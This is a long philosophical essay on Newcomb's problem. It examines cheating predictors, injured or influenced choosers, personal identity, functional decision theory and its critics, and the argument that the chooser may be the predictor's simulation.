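If a predictor never errs, a player might also naturally suspect that the contents were never really sealed and that the predictor will change them after seeing what she takes. According to Neal, McKay (2004) considered the possibility of cheating when discussing perfectly accurate predictors.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, builds this suspicion into a model. Let w be the player's probability that the predictor can still revise the box after seeing her choice, and let X be the amount in the box now. If the predictor can revise it, a one-boxer gets M and a two-boxer gets only K. If not, X stays where it is. The two choices are then worth:

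One-boxing: (1 − w) × X + w × M

Two-boxing: (1 − w) × X + K

The terms in X cancel, so one-boxing is better when w × M > K, or w > K/M. With the standard amounts, K/M is 0.001, so a player should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% confident that the predictor has finished moving. A causal theorist can accept this, because the player's choice may now influence what is in the box.

Weber calls this a resolution of the paradox, but a causal theorist can fairly object that Newcomb's rules set w at zero. The model is more useful as advice to someone facing real boxes. Few people would be 99.9% sure that a stranger's sealed box contained no trick, and someone who takes one box because of that doubt isn't rejecting CDT.

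For most players, doubt about the order of moves doesn't make the predictor easier to beat. In Weber's model, a predictor that knows w can forecast their choices perfectly by working out which option is better for them. The exception is a player who likes risk. Suppose that doubling an amount of money makes it worth four times as much to her, and that w is one in a thousand. If she thinks the box is empty, she takes only that box, hoping that the predictor will fill it. If she thinks it is full, she takes both, because the extra $1,000 is worth the small risk of losing the million. So if she worked out what the predictor had first put in the box, she would do the opposite of what it predicted, as the box with two lights does.

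In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, Bostrom (2001) describes a game in which, unlike in Weber's model, the player's confidence about the order of moves depends on what she is about to do. The predictor sometimes fills the box before the player chooses and sometimes waits to see what she takes. A second being, the Metapredictor, has an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the player. It tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

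An evidential theorist takes one box and expects $1 million. Bostrom says that a causal theorist will go back and forth forever. If she thinks she will take both boxes, she should conclude that the predictor is waiting to see what she does, so taking one box would make it put the million in. If she then decides on one box, she should conclude that the predictor has already moved, so she may as well take the extra $1,000.

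If the decision-maker trusts the Metapredictor completely, her probability that the predictor will move after her equals her probability that she will take both boxes. By Weber's threshold, CDT therefore favours one-boxing whenever she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that she will take both. A causal theorist whose deliberation settles at the one point where the two choices are equally good will be 99.9% sure of taking one box.

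Taking both boxes doesn't let her outsmart the predictor either. If the Metapredictor is right, the predictor won't have acted yet when she takes both, and it will then leave the opaque box empty.

### Changes the player arranges

A player might try to bring about the $400,000 case by bribing the organiser, before the examination, to raise the prize after the predictor has sealed the box. As with the bribed cleaner, a predictor that discovers the bribe will leave the opaque box empty. The player then gets $400,000 minus the bribe, when she could have had $1 million by not bribing the organiser.

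The player's plans won't include a change that other people impose, but the predictor may find signs of it elsewhere. If the organiser raises the prize every Friday, a predictor that studies earlier games can foresee the rise without learning more about the player. Even if she is astonished, she may find the opaque box empty because the predictor has already allowed for the rise.

She should also ask whether the organiser knew the forecast. If he raises the prize only when the opaque box is empty, as a consolation, she can infer from the rise that the million isn't there. She should take both boxes, but will leave with only $400,000. If he raises it only when the box is full, she can take both and expect $1,400,000. If he doesn't know what is in the box, she can't infer the forecast from his decision to raise the prize.

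A player who has always been willing to reconsider if the prizes change falls between the player who arranges a rise and the one who never imagined it. A thorough examination of her will reveal this willingness, but not whether the organiser is about to raise the prize. If nothing else suggests that he will, the predictor should forecast one-boxing and put the million in. If the organiser then unexpectedly raises the prize to $400,000, she can take both boxes and leave with $1,400,000.

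## Injury, outside influence and other changes in the chooser

The organiser changed the game by raising the prize, but the player was still the person the predictor had examined. An accident can change the player instead, as the falling branch did when it dazed her. A blow to the head can affect a person in several ways, and these effects don't all make the same kind of forecast wrong.

Suppose a player called Ruth would have taken only the opaque box, but after the predictor examines her and seals the box, a branch hits her on the way to the table. Her payoff depends partly on whether the predictor forecast her act or her *decision*. A forecast of her decision covers everything that happens to her until she makes up her mind, but not what her body does afterwards.

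### Three injuries

The blow may change how Ruth reasons or what she wants. Perhaps she can no longer follow the argument from the predictor's record, which used to impress her, and sees only that the contents of the boxes are fixed. Or perhaps she wakes with a craving for money she can see. Either way, she decides to take both boxes and does so.

A second kind of injury affects her movements but not her mind. She decides to take only the opaque box and reaches for it, but her weakened arm jerks and sweeps both boxes off the table, which counts as taking both under the rules.

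In the third case, she forgets the rules. She sees a closed box and an open one with $1,000 in it, and the organiser tells her only that she may have the closed box or both. She takes both, as almost anyone would. Her wants and her reasoning haven't changed, but she no longer has a reason to connect her choice with what is in the closed box. If the organiser explained the game again, she would go back to taking only the closed box.

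Assume that each predictor is perfect at its own kind of forecast. The results then follow from the definitions:

| What the injury does | Forecast of the act | Forecast of the decision | Forecast from the examined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her wants or reasoning | Two boxes: $1,000 | Two boxes: $1,000 | One box: $1,001,000 |
| Makes her arm slip | Two boxes: $1,000 | One box: $1,001,000 | One box: $1,001,000 |
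| Erases the rules from her memory | Two boxes: $1,000 | Two boxes: $1,000 | One box: $1,001,000 |

In every case where Ruth gets $1,001,000, the predictor said she would take one box and she took both. A forecast based on her state when she was examined was still right about what she would have done without the branch. In the case of the slip, a forecast of her decision was also right, because she did decide to take one box.

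Accidents can also cost a player money. Suppose a committed two-boxer drops the transparent box and the rules don't let her pick it up. The predictor left the opaque box empty, so she gets nothing.

An injury that happens after the sealing may have a cause that existed before the examination. If Ruth's arm jerks because of a stroke, the weak artery that caused the stroke may already have been there when the predictor scanned her head. A predictor that found the artery could have allowed for the stroke, so we can't tell from the date of an injury whether its cause was outside the examined information.

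### Slips and hardware faults

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a related problem in which people may fail to act as they decided. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that he credits to Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners think so much alike that each one's choice is evidence of the other's, though neither influences the other. Each may also slip, deciding to betray the other but staying silent, or the reverse. If one slips, the other is more likely to slip too.

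These slips are a problem for Ellery Eells's defence of evidential decision theory (EDT). He argued that a rational person's choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation. If she knows all of these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the other prisoner, so she betrays him, just as a causal theorist would. But she can know all of these and still not know whether she will slip. Her act is therefore evidence about his, and EDT again recommends silence.

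To save the defence, the prisoner has to believe something about her slips that Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Supposing that the other prisoner betrays her, it requires that

Pr(she decides on silence but betrays) = Pr(she decides on betrayal but stays silent).

Van Fraassen's prisoners break this condition, since one prisoner's slips towards betrayal are more likely when the other betrays her. Eells and Elliott Sober replied that a person should treat the direction of her slips as random. If she thinks that something will make her act match the other prisoner's whatever she decides, a theory of rational choice is no use to her.

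Armendt answers that only extreme cases are like that. He seems right, because slips can be correlated and still be rare. A surgeon whose hand slips once in a thousand operations still has good reason to plan the next operation.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that forecasts acts can take the role of the other prisoner. If it notices a tremor in Ruth's arm, it may leave the opaque box empty because it expects her to take both boxes by accident. Her slip and the empty box are then correlated, and she couldn't discover this by examining her beliefs and desires. A branch that falls without warning is a random slip.

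In an extreme case, a predictor could first decide whether Ruth will get the million, then hide a device in the box that acts on her brain. The device makes her take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, though to her the choice feels like ordinary deliberation. Her reasoning could make no difference, because the device makes the forecast come true.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the accident happens in the agent's brain. She can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an evidential theorist is almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, in which case she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1. A causal theorist takes the $100, because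 taking it doesn't cause cosmic rays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar agent that would pay to have itself reset if it found itself taking the better option.

In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning would not help Ruth outsmart a predictor that could follow it. Suppose she is so sure of being a one-boxer that she thinks only an accident after the sealing could make her take both boxes. Taking both would then be evidence of an accident, and the sealed box would probably be full, so the evidential rule seems to favor two-boxing. But if she takes both for this reason, there has been no accident, and the predictor would have left the sealed box empty.

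*Functional Decision Theory* also objects that causal theorists, when they imagine taking both boxes, change the player's physical act but keep her decision procedure fixed. The paper compares this to imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer to 6288 + 1048. Ruth's slipping arm is more like a broken calculator. Her act changes while her decision stays the same, and the million stays where it is. But she can't make this happen by deciding to, because then her decision would change as well.

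### An accident, or an exploited accident

In the cases where Ruth left with $1,001,000, she falsified the forecast by accident. Her arm moved against her decision, or she had forgotten the rules and didn't know there was a forecast to beat. Even if the blow changed her reasoning, she took both boxes because the contents were fixed, not because she thought the predictor had made a mistake. One could still say that she outsmarted the predictor, because money is the score in this game and she got the highest possible score. But if a footballer slips as he takes a penalty and scores by sending the ball the opposite way from the goalkeeper's dive, nobody would say that he fooled the goalkeeper.

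Now suppose that Ruth comes round, remembers the rules and works out what the accident means. She reasons that she was a one-boxer at the examination, that the predictor can't have known about the branch, and that without it she would never have considered taking both boxes. She concludes that the million is probably there and takes both. She has outsmarted the predictor, provided it forecast only from her state at the examination. In the same way, if the footballer slips, sees the goalkeeper dive and taps the ball into the other corner, he has beaten the goalkeeper even though he never planned to slip.

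Ruth's knowledge matters because, under Neal's conditions for the game, nothing a player knows should change her probability that the forecast is correct, given the act she chooses. Neal gives the example of a player who knows she has a headache. Normally this would make no difference, but Ruth knows that hers came from a branch the predictor didn't foresee, so she should expect the forecast to be wrong if she takes both boxes. By Neal's conditions she is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, and the two theories no longer disagree. If the predictor identifies one-boxers correctly nine times in ten, two-boxing is worth $901,000 to her and one-boxing is worth $900,000.

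We can test Ruth's argument by removing the branch. The argument is then that she was a one-boxer at the examination, so the million is there, so she should take both boxes. Any uninjured player can reason this way, and a thorough predictor would have foreseen that Ruth would. The branch has to explain why the predictor couldn't foresee her reasoning, and it does so only if she wouldn't have reasoned this way without it.

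The examination might still have shown that she was willing to exploit an injury, but the predictor could fill the box anyway. For example, a programmer might read a computer program before filling the box for it. The program takes one box unless a self-check finds that its memory is damaged, in which case it takes both. The programmer notices this instruction but puts the million in because he knows that such faults are rare. If a cosmic ray then damages the memory, the program takes both boxes and its owner gets $1,001,000.

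But suppose the self-check is so sensitive that it reports damage on every run. The programmer can see this too, so he leaves the box empty. Some people would be like this program. A headache, a bad night or odd-tasting coffee would convince them that they weren't the person the predictor had examined. If such a player would find an excuse in more than half of her games, the predictor's best forecast is that she will take both boxes, even if it can't foresee which excuse she will find.

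Ruth also has to be right about what she was like before the accident, and a blow to the head may have damaged that memory. If she was already going to take both boxes, the opaque one is probably empty. Taking both is still the better choice, but it gets her only $1,000.

### Drugs, hypnosis and brain lesions

The contract requires the player to pay a friend $5,000 if she takes both boxes, which deters her only if she still cares about $5,000 when she chooses. It won't stop her if a drug makes her indifferent to money or a brain lesion makes the open box irresistible.

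Making a resolution or signing a contract changes the disposition that the predictor will examine, but it doesn't change whether the player will develop a lesion. Ordinary commitments can also fail, since a player who resolves to take one box may find the second irresistible when she sees it. She can strengthen a weak commitment by raising the penalty for breaking it, but no penalty will deter someone who has stopped caring about penalties.

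What she can do is protect herself by means that don't depend on her later reasons. Suppose Ruth has a known condition that gives her arm a 30% chance of jerking and sweeping up both boxes, and that the predictor forecasts the act perfectly. If she sincerely intends to take one box, she can expect

0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $700,300.

A friend who steadied her arm would guarantee her the million, so his help is worth up to $299,700. She wouldn't need him if the predictor had looked only at her opinions, because the box would be full and a jerk of the arm would gain her another $1,000.

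The timing of such a change matters, and Sjölander's causal diagram of Newcomb's problem provides a way to measure how much. In the diagram, the player's decision theory can influence the forecast, because it may show in her eye movements, body language or neural activity. When someone changes her theory from outside, the predictor can adapt only if the theory influences the forecast; otherwise, its forecasts may stop being accurate. Sjölander has in mind a policy-maker who changes how a whole population makes decisions, perhaps through education, but we can apply his reasoning to a drug that turns one-boxers into two-boxers.

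Let Δ be the amount by which the drug raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. The drug gains the player K, because she now takes the transparent box, and costs her Δ × M on average. She comes out ahead only if

Δ < K/M, which is 0.001 with the standard amounts.

If she takes the drug after the sealing, Δ is zero and she gains $1,000. If she takes it before the examination and it raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by 0.2 percentage points, she loses $1,000 on average. Δ depends on what the predictor can detect, so a drug that left no trace at the examination would work as well as one taken afterwards.

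Suppose a hypnotist secretly plants a suggestion in a player's mind the day before the predictor examines her, and a bell triggers it after the sealing. She sincerely tells the predictor that she will take one box. A predictor that relies on her answers will put the million in, and when the bell rings she will take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. A predictor that could find the suggestion in her brain, and knew about the bell, would leave the box empty. She hasn't outsmarted anyone in either case, though the hypnotist has a better claim to have outsmarted the first predictor, at least if he gets a share of the money.

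The examination might also change the player. Neal requires that it alter her thinking only in mundane ways, such as by boring her. Without this rule, a predictor might sedate a nervous player for a brain scan and forecast what she would do while sedated. That forecast might be wrong because the sedative would have worn off by the time she reached the boxes.

### Leaving the choice to friends

A player can also seek out an outside influence. Suppose a predictor has one machine that scans the player's brain and another that scans everything around her that might influence her. It tells her that the second machine is broken. The predictor knows exactly what she would decide on her own, but not what she would decide if a new influence reached her between the scan and the choice. The contents of the boxes depend only on her brain scan, so no such influence will change them. The predictor then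 leaves for another solar system.

The player phones two friends who are decision theorists, one a one-boxer and the other a two-boxer. They find that they agree, but before answering they ask whether she will follow their advice or might do the opposite. She promises to do whatever they say, regardless of her own intuition, as long as they agree. They also check that the second machine really was broken and that the predictor scanned only her brain, not theirs. They then tell her to take both boxes. She does, and gets either $1,000 or $1,001,000.

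When she asks how they came to agree, they say that she moved the decision to the present by handing it over. What she would have done on her own no longer matters, so the dominance argument applies.

A two-boxer would advise the player to take both boxes anyway, but a one-boxer can do so too without giving up his usual view. His usual case for one-boxing fails here because the contents depend on what the player would have done if left to choose alone, and his advice is no evidence about that. Let p be the probability that she would have taken only one box, M the prize in the opaque box if she was predicted to do so, and K the amount in the other box. Advising her to take one box is worth p × M, and advising her to take both is worth p × M + K.

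The friends' advice falls outside the forecast only because the predictor's second machine was broken, though, not because the player decides in the present. A player who thinks the problem through alone in front of the boxes also decides in the present, and the brain scan covers her. The advice is easy to predict, since any two decision theorists who accepted this argument would give it. If the machine had worked, the predictor could have foreseen the call, the promise and the answer, and it would have left the opaque box empty.

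Asking for help may be some evidence that she would have taken both boxes on her own, since a person who phones around for a way to get an extra $1,000 is perhaps the kind of person who takes both anyway. The contents of the opaque box depend on what she would have done if nobody had answered the phone. It is full if she would have given up and taken only the opaque box, and empty if she would have taken both, in which case her friends have gained her nothing. It is also empty if she would have worked out their argument herself and acted on it, because the scan covers her own reasoning.

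Once she has phoned, the friends' advice is right whatever p is. Whether she should phone at all is a separate question. If she phones nobody and takes one box, she gets $1,000,000, because the predictor is never wrong about what she would do alone. If she phones and follows the advice, she can expect p × M + K, where p is now the probability that a person who phones would have taken one box alone. By the evidential rule, phoning is better only if

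p × M + K > M, that is, when p > 0.999.

If half the people who phone would have taken both boxes without the call, callers average $501,000. So an evidential theorist should be reluctant to phone, unless she is almost certain that wanting advice is no evidence of what she would do without it. A causal theorist doesn't need the advice, because she would take both boxes anyway.

A player who would have taken only one box without the call, and who phones her friends to exploit the broken machine, does outsmart this predictor and gains $1,000. But the predictor had told her that it couldn't foresee what her friends might persuade her to do.

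*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) discusses Schlesinger's 1974 example of a well-wisher who can see into the closed box and would always advise the player to take both boxes. The paper argues that Newcomb's problem still arises if somebody else knows the contents, but not if the player does.

Unlike the cleaner, who told the player that the million was there, the well-wisher doesn't reveal the box's contents, since he gives the same advice whether it is full or empty. If every player hears and follows his advice, the predictor only has to predict two-boxing every time, and each player gets $1,000. His advice would get a player the million as well only if the predictor had failed to account for it.

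### A predictor that has scanned everything

Now suppose the predictor has scanned everyone's brain, every piece of writing and every particle in the observable universe. It knows whom the player will talk to, what she will read, including books not yet written, and whether any of it will persuade her. Before leaving, it says that nothing can surprise it.

She thinks of phoning her friends, but this time she expects them to go back to their old argument, and they might bring in more people and books without settling anything. Then she remembers a day several years ago when she last read about a problem like this and made up her mind. She concludes that this was what mattered, and that she knows what is in the box.

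She is right that her friends can't help her beat this predictor, because it predicts what she will actually do. The one-boxing friend now has his usual reason for advising one box, because the predictor took his advice into account when it filled the boxes.

Events since that day can still matter. A conversation after the scan had no connection with the contents of the box when the second machine was broken, but now it does. Suppose she was a two-boxer on the day she remembers, but tonight she will call a friend who will convince her that she was wrong. The predictor foresaw this and put the million in, so she would be mistaken to infer from her old opinion that the box was empty. If she were instead going to act on that opinion without making the call, the predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty. She would then be right about the box, but get only $1,000.

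## What makes the chooser the same agent the predictor examined

A player who has changed since the examination might argue that the forecast no longer applies to her because the predictor examined a different person. Whether this argument works depends on what makes someone a different person.

There are at least four standards for judging whether the chooser is the same agent the predictor examined. One requires the same human being, the living body that left the examination room. Another requires psychological continuity, meaning the chooser's memories, aims and character carry on from those of the person examined. A narrower standard requires only the same decision procedure, the way the chooser gets from information to a choice. The narrowest requires only the same answer to one question, whether to take one box or two.

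Suppose the predictor examines Ruth, a one-boxer, and puts the million in the box. The chooser might then be an exact copy of Ruth made after the examination, or a near-copy who has forgotten last year and likes risk a little more. It might be Ruth herself, after a blow from a branch has left her craving money she can see, or a friend she asks to choose for her. In a fifth case, the player is a one-boxing program. The programmer reads its code and fills the box, and then somebody changes the line that sets the colour of the program's display.

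| Who chooses | Same human being? | Psychologically continuous? | Same procedure? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of Ruth | No | Yes, if a copy can inherit a mind | Yes | Yes, in the same surroundings |
| Near-copy of Ruth | No | Largely | Nearly | Probably |
| Ruth after the injury | Yes | Largely | No | No |
| Program with one line altered | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Depends on what counts as the procedure | Yes |
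| Ruth's friend | No | No | Perhaps not | Only if he is a one-boxer |

After her injury, Ruth is still the same woman with the same past, but she takes both boxes, while her copy, who is a different person, takes one. A prediction based on the state the predictor examined therefore matches the copy's choice but not Ruth's.

The program shows that "same procedure" can mean different things. If the procedure is the full text of the code, even correcting a spelling mistake creates a new procedure, but if it is the rule that connects inputs to choices, the altered program still has the same procedure. Whether a line is irrelevant also depends on the rest of the program. If this program decided by counting the characters in its own code, and took one box only when the total was odd, changing "red" to "blue" would add a character and so change its choice.

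### What the predictor needs

All this suggests that a predictor needs reliable agreement between forecast and choice, but doesn't need the chooser to be the person it examined. That seems right, as long as lucky matches don't count as reliable agreement. Ruth's friend might take one box because he has a bad back and can only carry one. The forecast would then be correct by luck, and we couldn't use it to judge how the predictor would do with her other friends.

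Neal describes a game in which the predictor never examines the player at all. It studies a sample of people from some population, such as the adults of Toronto, and estimates how many would take one box. If most would, it puts the million in every player's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves every box empty. The players know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Take a player who considers herself typical and at first thinks the two proportions equally likely. If she takes one box, her probability that most people do the same is

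(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

So R is 0.8 for her, although the predictor knows nothing about her except that she lives in Toronto. Nobody would say she is the same agent as the people in the sample.

Reliable agreement doesn't settle what she should do, however, because an evidential theorist takes one box in this game and a causal theorist takes both. Since every player's opaque box has the same contents, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. Neal observes that the usual objection to two-boxers, that they end up poorer, therefore doesn't apply here.

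Whether the forecast is right therefore doesn't depend on whether the player has become a new person. Suppose a man converts to a new religion after the examination, changes his name and drops his old friends, but would take one box both before and after. The forecast about him is right. Another man seems unchanged to everyone who knows him, but he has since read an article that persuaded him to take both boxes. If the predictor couldn't have known about the article, its forecast about him is wrong.

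### Two outputs of one computation

Some theorists think that how the forecast and the choice come to agree should affect the decision. Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), use the decision procedure as their standard. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain that a follower of FDT asks which output of her decision function, rather than which physical act, would lead to the best outcome. If the predictor made its forecast by running that function, the forecast and the choice are outputs of the same computation. So when she supposes that she takes one box, she must also suppose that the predictor forecast it.

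*Functional Decision Theory* compares this to two working calculators, which show the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. The paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence. Ordinary causal influence is a special case of it, but statistical correlation alone is not enough.

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes the theory's rule in a form that we can set beside the rules for EDT and CDT:

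FDT: value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ † A) × V(Sᵢ & A)

Pr(S † A) is the probability that S would hold if the player's procedure had the output A. If the predictor ran that procedure and is right 90% of the time, FDT gives the same values as EDT, and she should take one box. If the predictor based the forecast on the player's nationality, her procedure's output makes no difference to the forecast. FDT then gives the same values as CDT, and she should take both boxes.

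Under FDT, Ruth's exact copy should take one box, even though the predictor never met the copy. The injured Ruth should take both, provided she knows that the branch gave her a procedure the predictor didn't run. The friend should also take both, if the predictor didn't examine him or foresee that Ruth would consult him.

The rule has a difficulty that the other two seem to avoid. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum, so asking what would happen if the output were different means supposing something logically impossible, as *Functional Decision Theory* accepts. MacAskill discusses its example, a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He thinks the laws of nature there would be radically unlike ours, perhaps with no atoms, so comparing that world with ours would hardly help a player decide which boxes to take. Abram Demski, who defends theories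 of this kind in the comments on MacAskill's post, calls this a "grave difficulty" and adds that any theory will face it once an agent can prove what it is going to do.

### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. For 2 + 3, it displays "−5." If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the machine runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. If the sign means what it means here, the machine adds the numbers and then negates the result. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machine itself determines which algorithm it runs. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor ran your algorithm, and functional decision theory gives no definite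 advice.

A theory of computation might settle whether the chooser is the same agent the predictor examined. But as MacAskill says, most such theories match physical states to steps of a computation, and they allow a great many matchings. Under one of them, part of the US economy might happen to run the player's decision procedure. Supposing that the procedure had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

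One reply in the comments is that the two calculators are isomorphic: we can translate every state of one into a state of the other, so we needn't ask whether they are "really" the same. If your simulation answers in French, you can still compare "one box" with "une boîte." We choose this translation because it is the one that matters to the problem. Demski replies that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computation is running, for instance to say whether an animal is suffering. He adds that what depends on a procedure's output might be a matter of the player's own judgement, as probabilities are for many theorists. He agrees that a satisfactory account would have to rule out the case of the economy, and he doesn't claim to have one.

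The reply about translation works for the boxes because the rule for filling them supplies the interpretation. Suppose a simulated Ruth lights a left or a right lamp, and a machine puts in the million when the left one lights. Whatever anybody thinks the lamps mean, the left lamp works as a forecast of one-boxing, and we can check it against what Ruth does. So MacAskill's objection leaves the agreement between forecast and choice definite. It still counts against functional decision theory, which needs an account of what else would have been different if Ruth's procedure had given another answer. We can't work out from the lamps how the economy, for example, would have differed.

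MacAskill's simpler objection is that few predictors would run anything like your algorithm. One might rely on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Another might paint the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. Functional decision theory seems to recommend two-boxing against both, though its main attraction was supposed to be that it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Demski is willing to accept this, since he isn't sure that anyone should take one box against such crude methods. He also suggests that the link between your choice and the prediction may be weak rather than absent. If a tenth of Scots became two-boxers because of the same childhood fairy tale, supposing that one of them chose differently might mean supposing that they all did, though a tenth may be too few to change the forecast.

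Demski's position is consistent, but it gives up the simplest argument for one-boxing, which is the predictor's record. A predictor who relies on nationality could in principle have as good a record as one who runs simulations, and someone convinced by the record will want to take one box against either.

### Twins and near-copies

Two copies of one agent can face a choice that involves no predictor. Neal tells a story about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can secretly change her payment into $1,000 for herself. Whatever Sue does, Alice gets $1,000 more by making the change. But if both make it, each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in 1979 that each prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's choice as the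 prediction.

Now suppose Alice and Sue are two runs of one deterministic program with the same inputs. Unless a machine breaks down, they will do the same thing, so each gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Under CDT, each should still take the $1,000, since neither can influence the other. This is harder to accept than two-boxing, because a two-boxer can complain that the predictor reserves its million for irrational people, but here nobody is rewarding a way of thinking.

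The argument for leaving the payment alone can hold even if Alice and Sue differ considerably. Let r be Alice's probability that Sue's choice will match hers, whichever it is. Under EDT, leaving the payment alone is better whenever r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Neal also considers the case where Alice and Sue are merely members of the same population of embezzlers, so Alice's choice is only a small piece of evidence about what such people do. Even then, leaving the payment alone is better under EDT unless Alice already knows as much as she would from watching about 1,000 of them choose, half each way.

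Functional decision theory is stricter, because it requires the chooser and the agent the predictor examined to share a decision procedure. Twins wearing different hats can still share one. They might even want different things, such as money for different charities, and still reason from wants to choices in the same way. But if only one twin sees a light that means "the other has already chosen," she might start to think that her choice no longer matters, while her twin does not. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a predictor that simulates a player should let the simulated player believe that the box is already sealed. Otherwise, the predictor will learn what she does in a different situation.

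How much the chooser can differ from the agent the predictor examined before the argument fails also depends on the question. Near-copies asked to name any number up to 1,000 would soon give different answers, since a stray memory could decide the choice. Asked whether to accept twice their salary for the same job, they would nearly always give the same answer. So a near-copy could predict very well whether you will take one box, even if it were useless for predicting what you will draw on the notepad while you think.

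Near-copies can differ by any amount, but two algorithms seem to be either the same or not. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory must therefore switch its advice suddenly. For example, if we gradually changed a gene into something more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point switch the advice from two-boxing to one-boxing. Several commenters replied that choices often switch suddenly. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, you will at some point prefer the other. This only partly answers the objection, because you hardly care which hotel you get near the switching point, whereas one-boxing and two-boxing can be worth very different amounts just before and after the switch.

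Treutlein suggests in a forum comment that gradual change could come from uncertainty, since we are usually unsure which algorithm someone else is running. Two fully specified algorithms are either logically identical or not, but that uncertainty can vary smoothly. He also raises the awkward possibility that humans would never count as correlated with anything. No two people run exactly the same algorithm, so a theory that requires exact identity would be of little use to them.

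### Why the causal theorist is unmoved

A causal theorist can accept any of these standards and still take both boxes. Suppose the predictor examined my exact copy, then filled the box and sealed it. I may decide that the copy counts as me, but that doesn't change what is in the box.

Neal illustrates this with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor achieves an R of 0.8. The two groups differ in food, churches, books and family ties, and some of these differences may affect how people think about boxes. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A player in this town can't tell what links her choice to the forecast, but she knows the link was in place before the predictor sealed the box. Neal thinks that if she knew every detail of the link, she would clearly see that she should take both boxes, so she should take both even without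 knowing.

According to Neal, the philosopher John Pollock used a similar argument about a predictor who reads a single gene. You could pay $500 for a test that reveals which variant you have, and therefore what is in the box. Pollock says you would then take both boxes whatever the result, so you should save the $500 and take both now. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Your choice is evidence about the contents only before the test, so a different choice can be right afterwards. This is a fair defence of EDT, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter.

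A follower of functional decision theory would say that a causal theorist facing an exact copy of herself is imagining something impossible when she supposes that her answer changes while the copy's stays the same. The causal theorist can agree that this will never happen. She asks what her act would cause, and her act has no effect on the copy.

### You might be the simulation

Even a causal theorist may have a reason to take one box if the predictor works by running a copy of the player. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. His player remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and some candy bars, counts 27 letters in the words, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have had to follow each of those thoughts. Aaronson calls the task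 "you-complete," meaning that anyone who could do it could predict anything else about you. He concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you can't tell whether you are the copy. If you are, your choice decides whether the real player gets the million, so you should take one box.

A reader objected that the predictor has to forecast only the choice of boxes, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base that choice on any memory or feeling. But most players don't choose by counting letters, and a predictor could do very well by predicting only those players correctly. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether each player knew and accepted it.

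Neal makes a more careful version of the argument. He thinks a predictor could be fairly accurate by sorting people into groups, without simulating anyone, but that an R of 0.9999 would require simulating each player's thoughts in detail, because even a pencil lead breaking during a calculation might change someone's choice. He adds that quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation.

Neal's argument depends on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together rather than on what they are made of, and he states this assumption openly. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a player would be conscious, and its experience would feel just like the real player's. If simulations feel nothing, you can be sure that you aren't one. Neal would then treat the forecast like one based on nationality and take both boxes.

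He also assumes that the simulated player wants the real one to get the money. The real player's payoffs are then:

| | You are real, and the simulation took one | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real player takes one | You are simulated, and the real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
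| Advantage of taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better on average by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

This is a causal calculation because the simulated player's choice helps determine what goes into the box. EDT also recommends taking one box here, with an advantage of R × $999,000.

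The odds needn't be even. Let s be the player's probability, at the moment of choice, that the forecast still varies with what she chooses, which here is her probability of being the simulation. CDT recommends one-boxing when

s × M > (1 − s) × K, that is, when s > K/(M + K).

With the standard amounts this is just under 0.001, almost the same as Weber's threshold for a player who suspects that the predictor hasn't finished moving. The two figures are close because a player who may be the simulation also can't be sure that her choice comes after the box is sealed. Neal allows that someone might refuse to call this Newcomb's problem for that reason.

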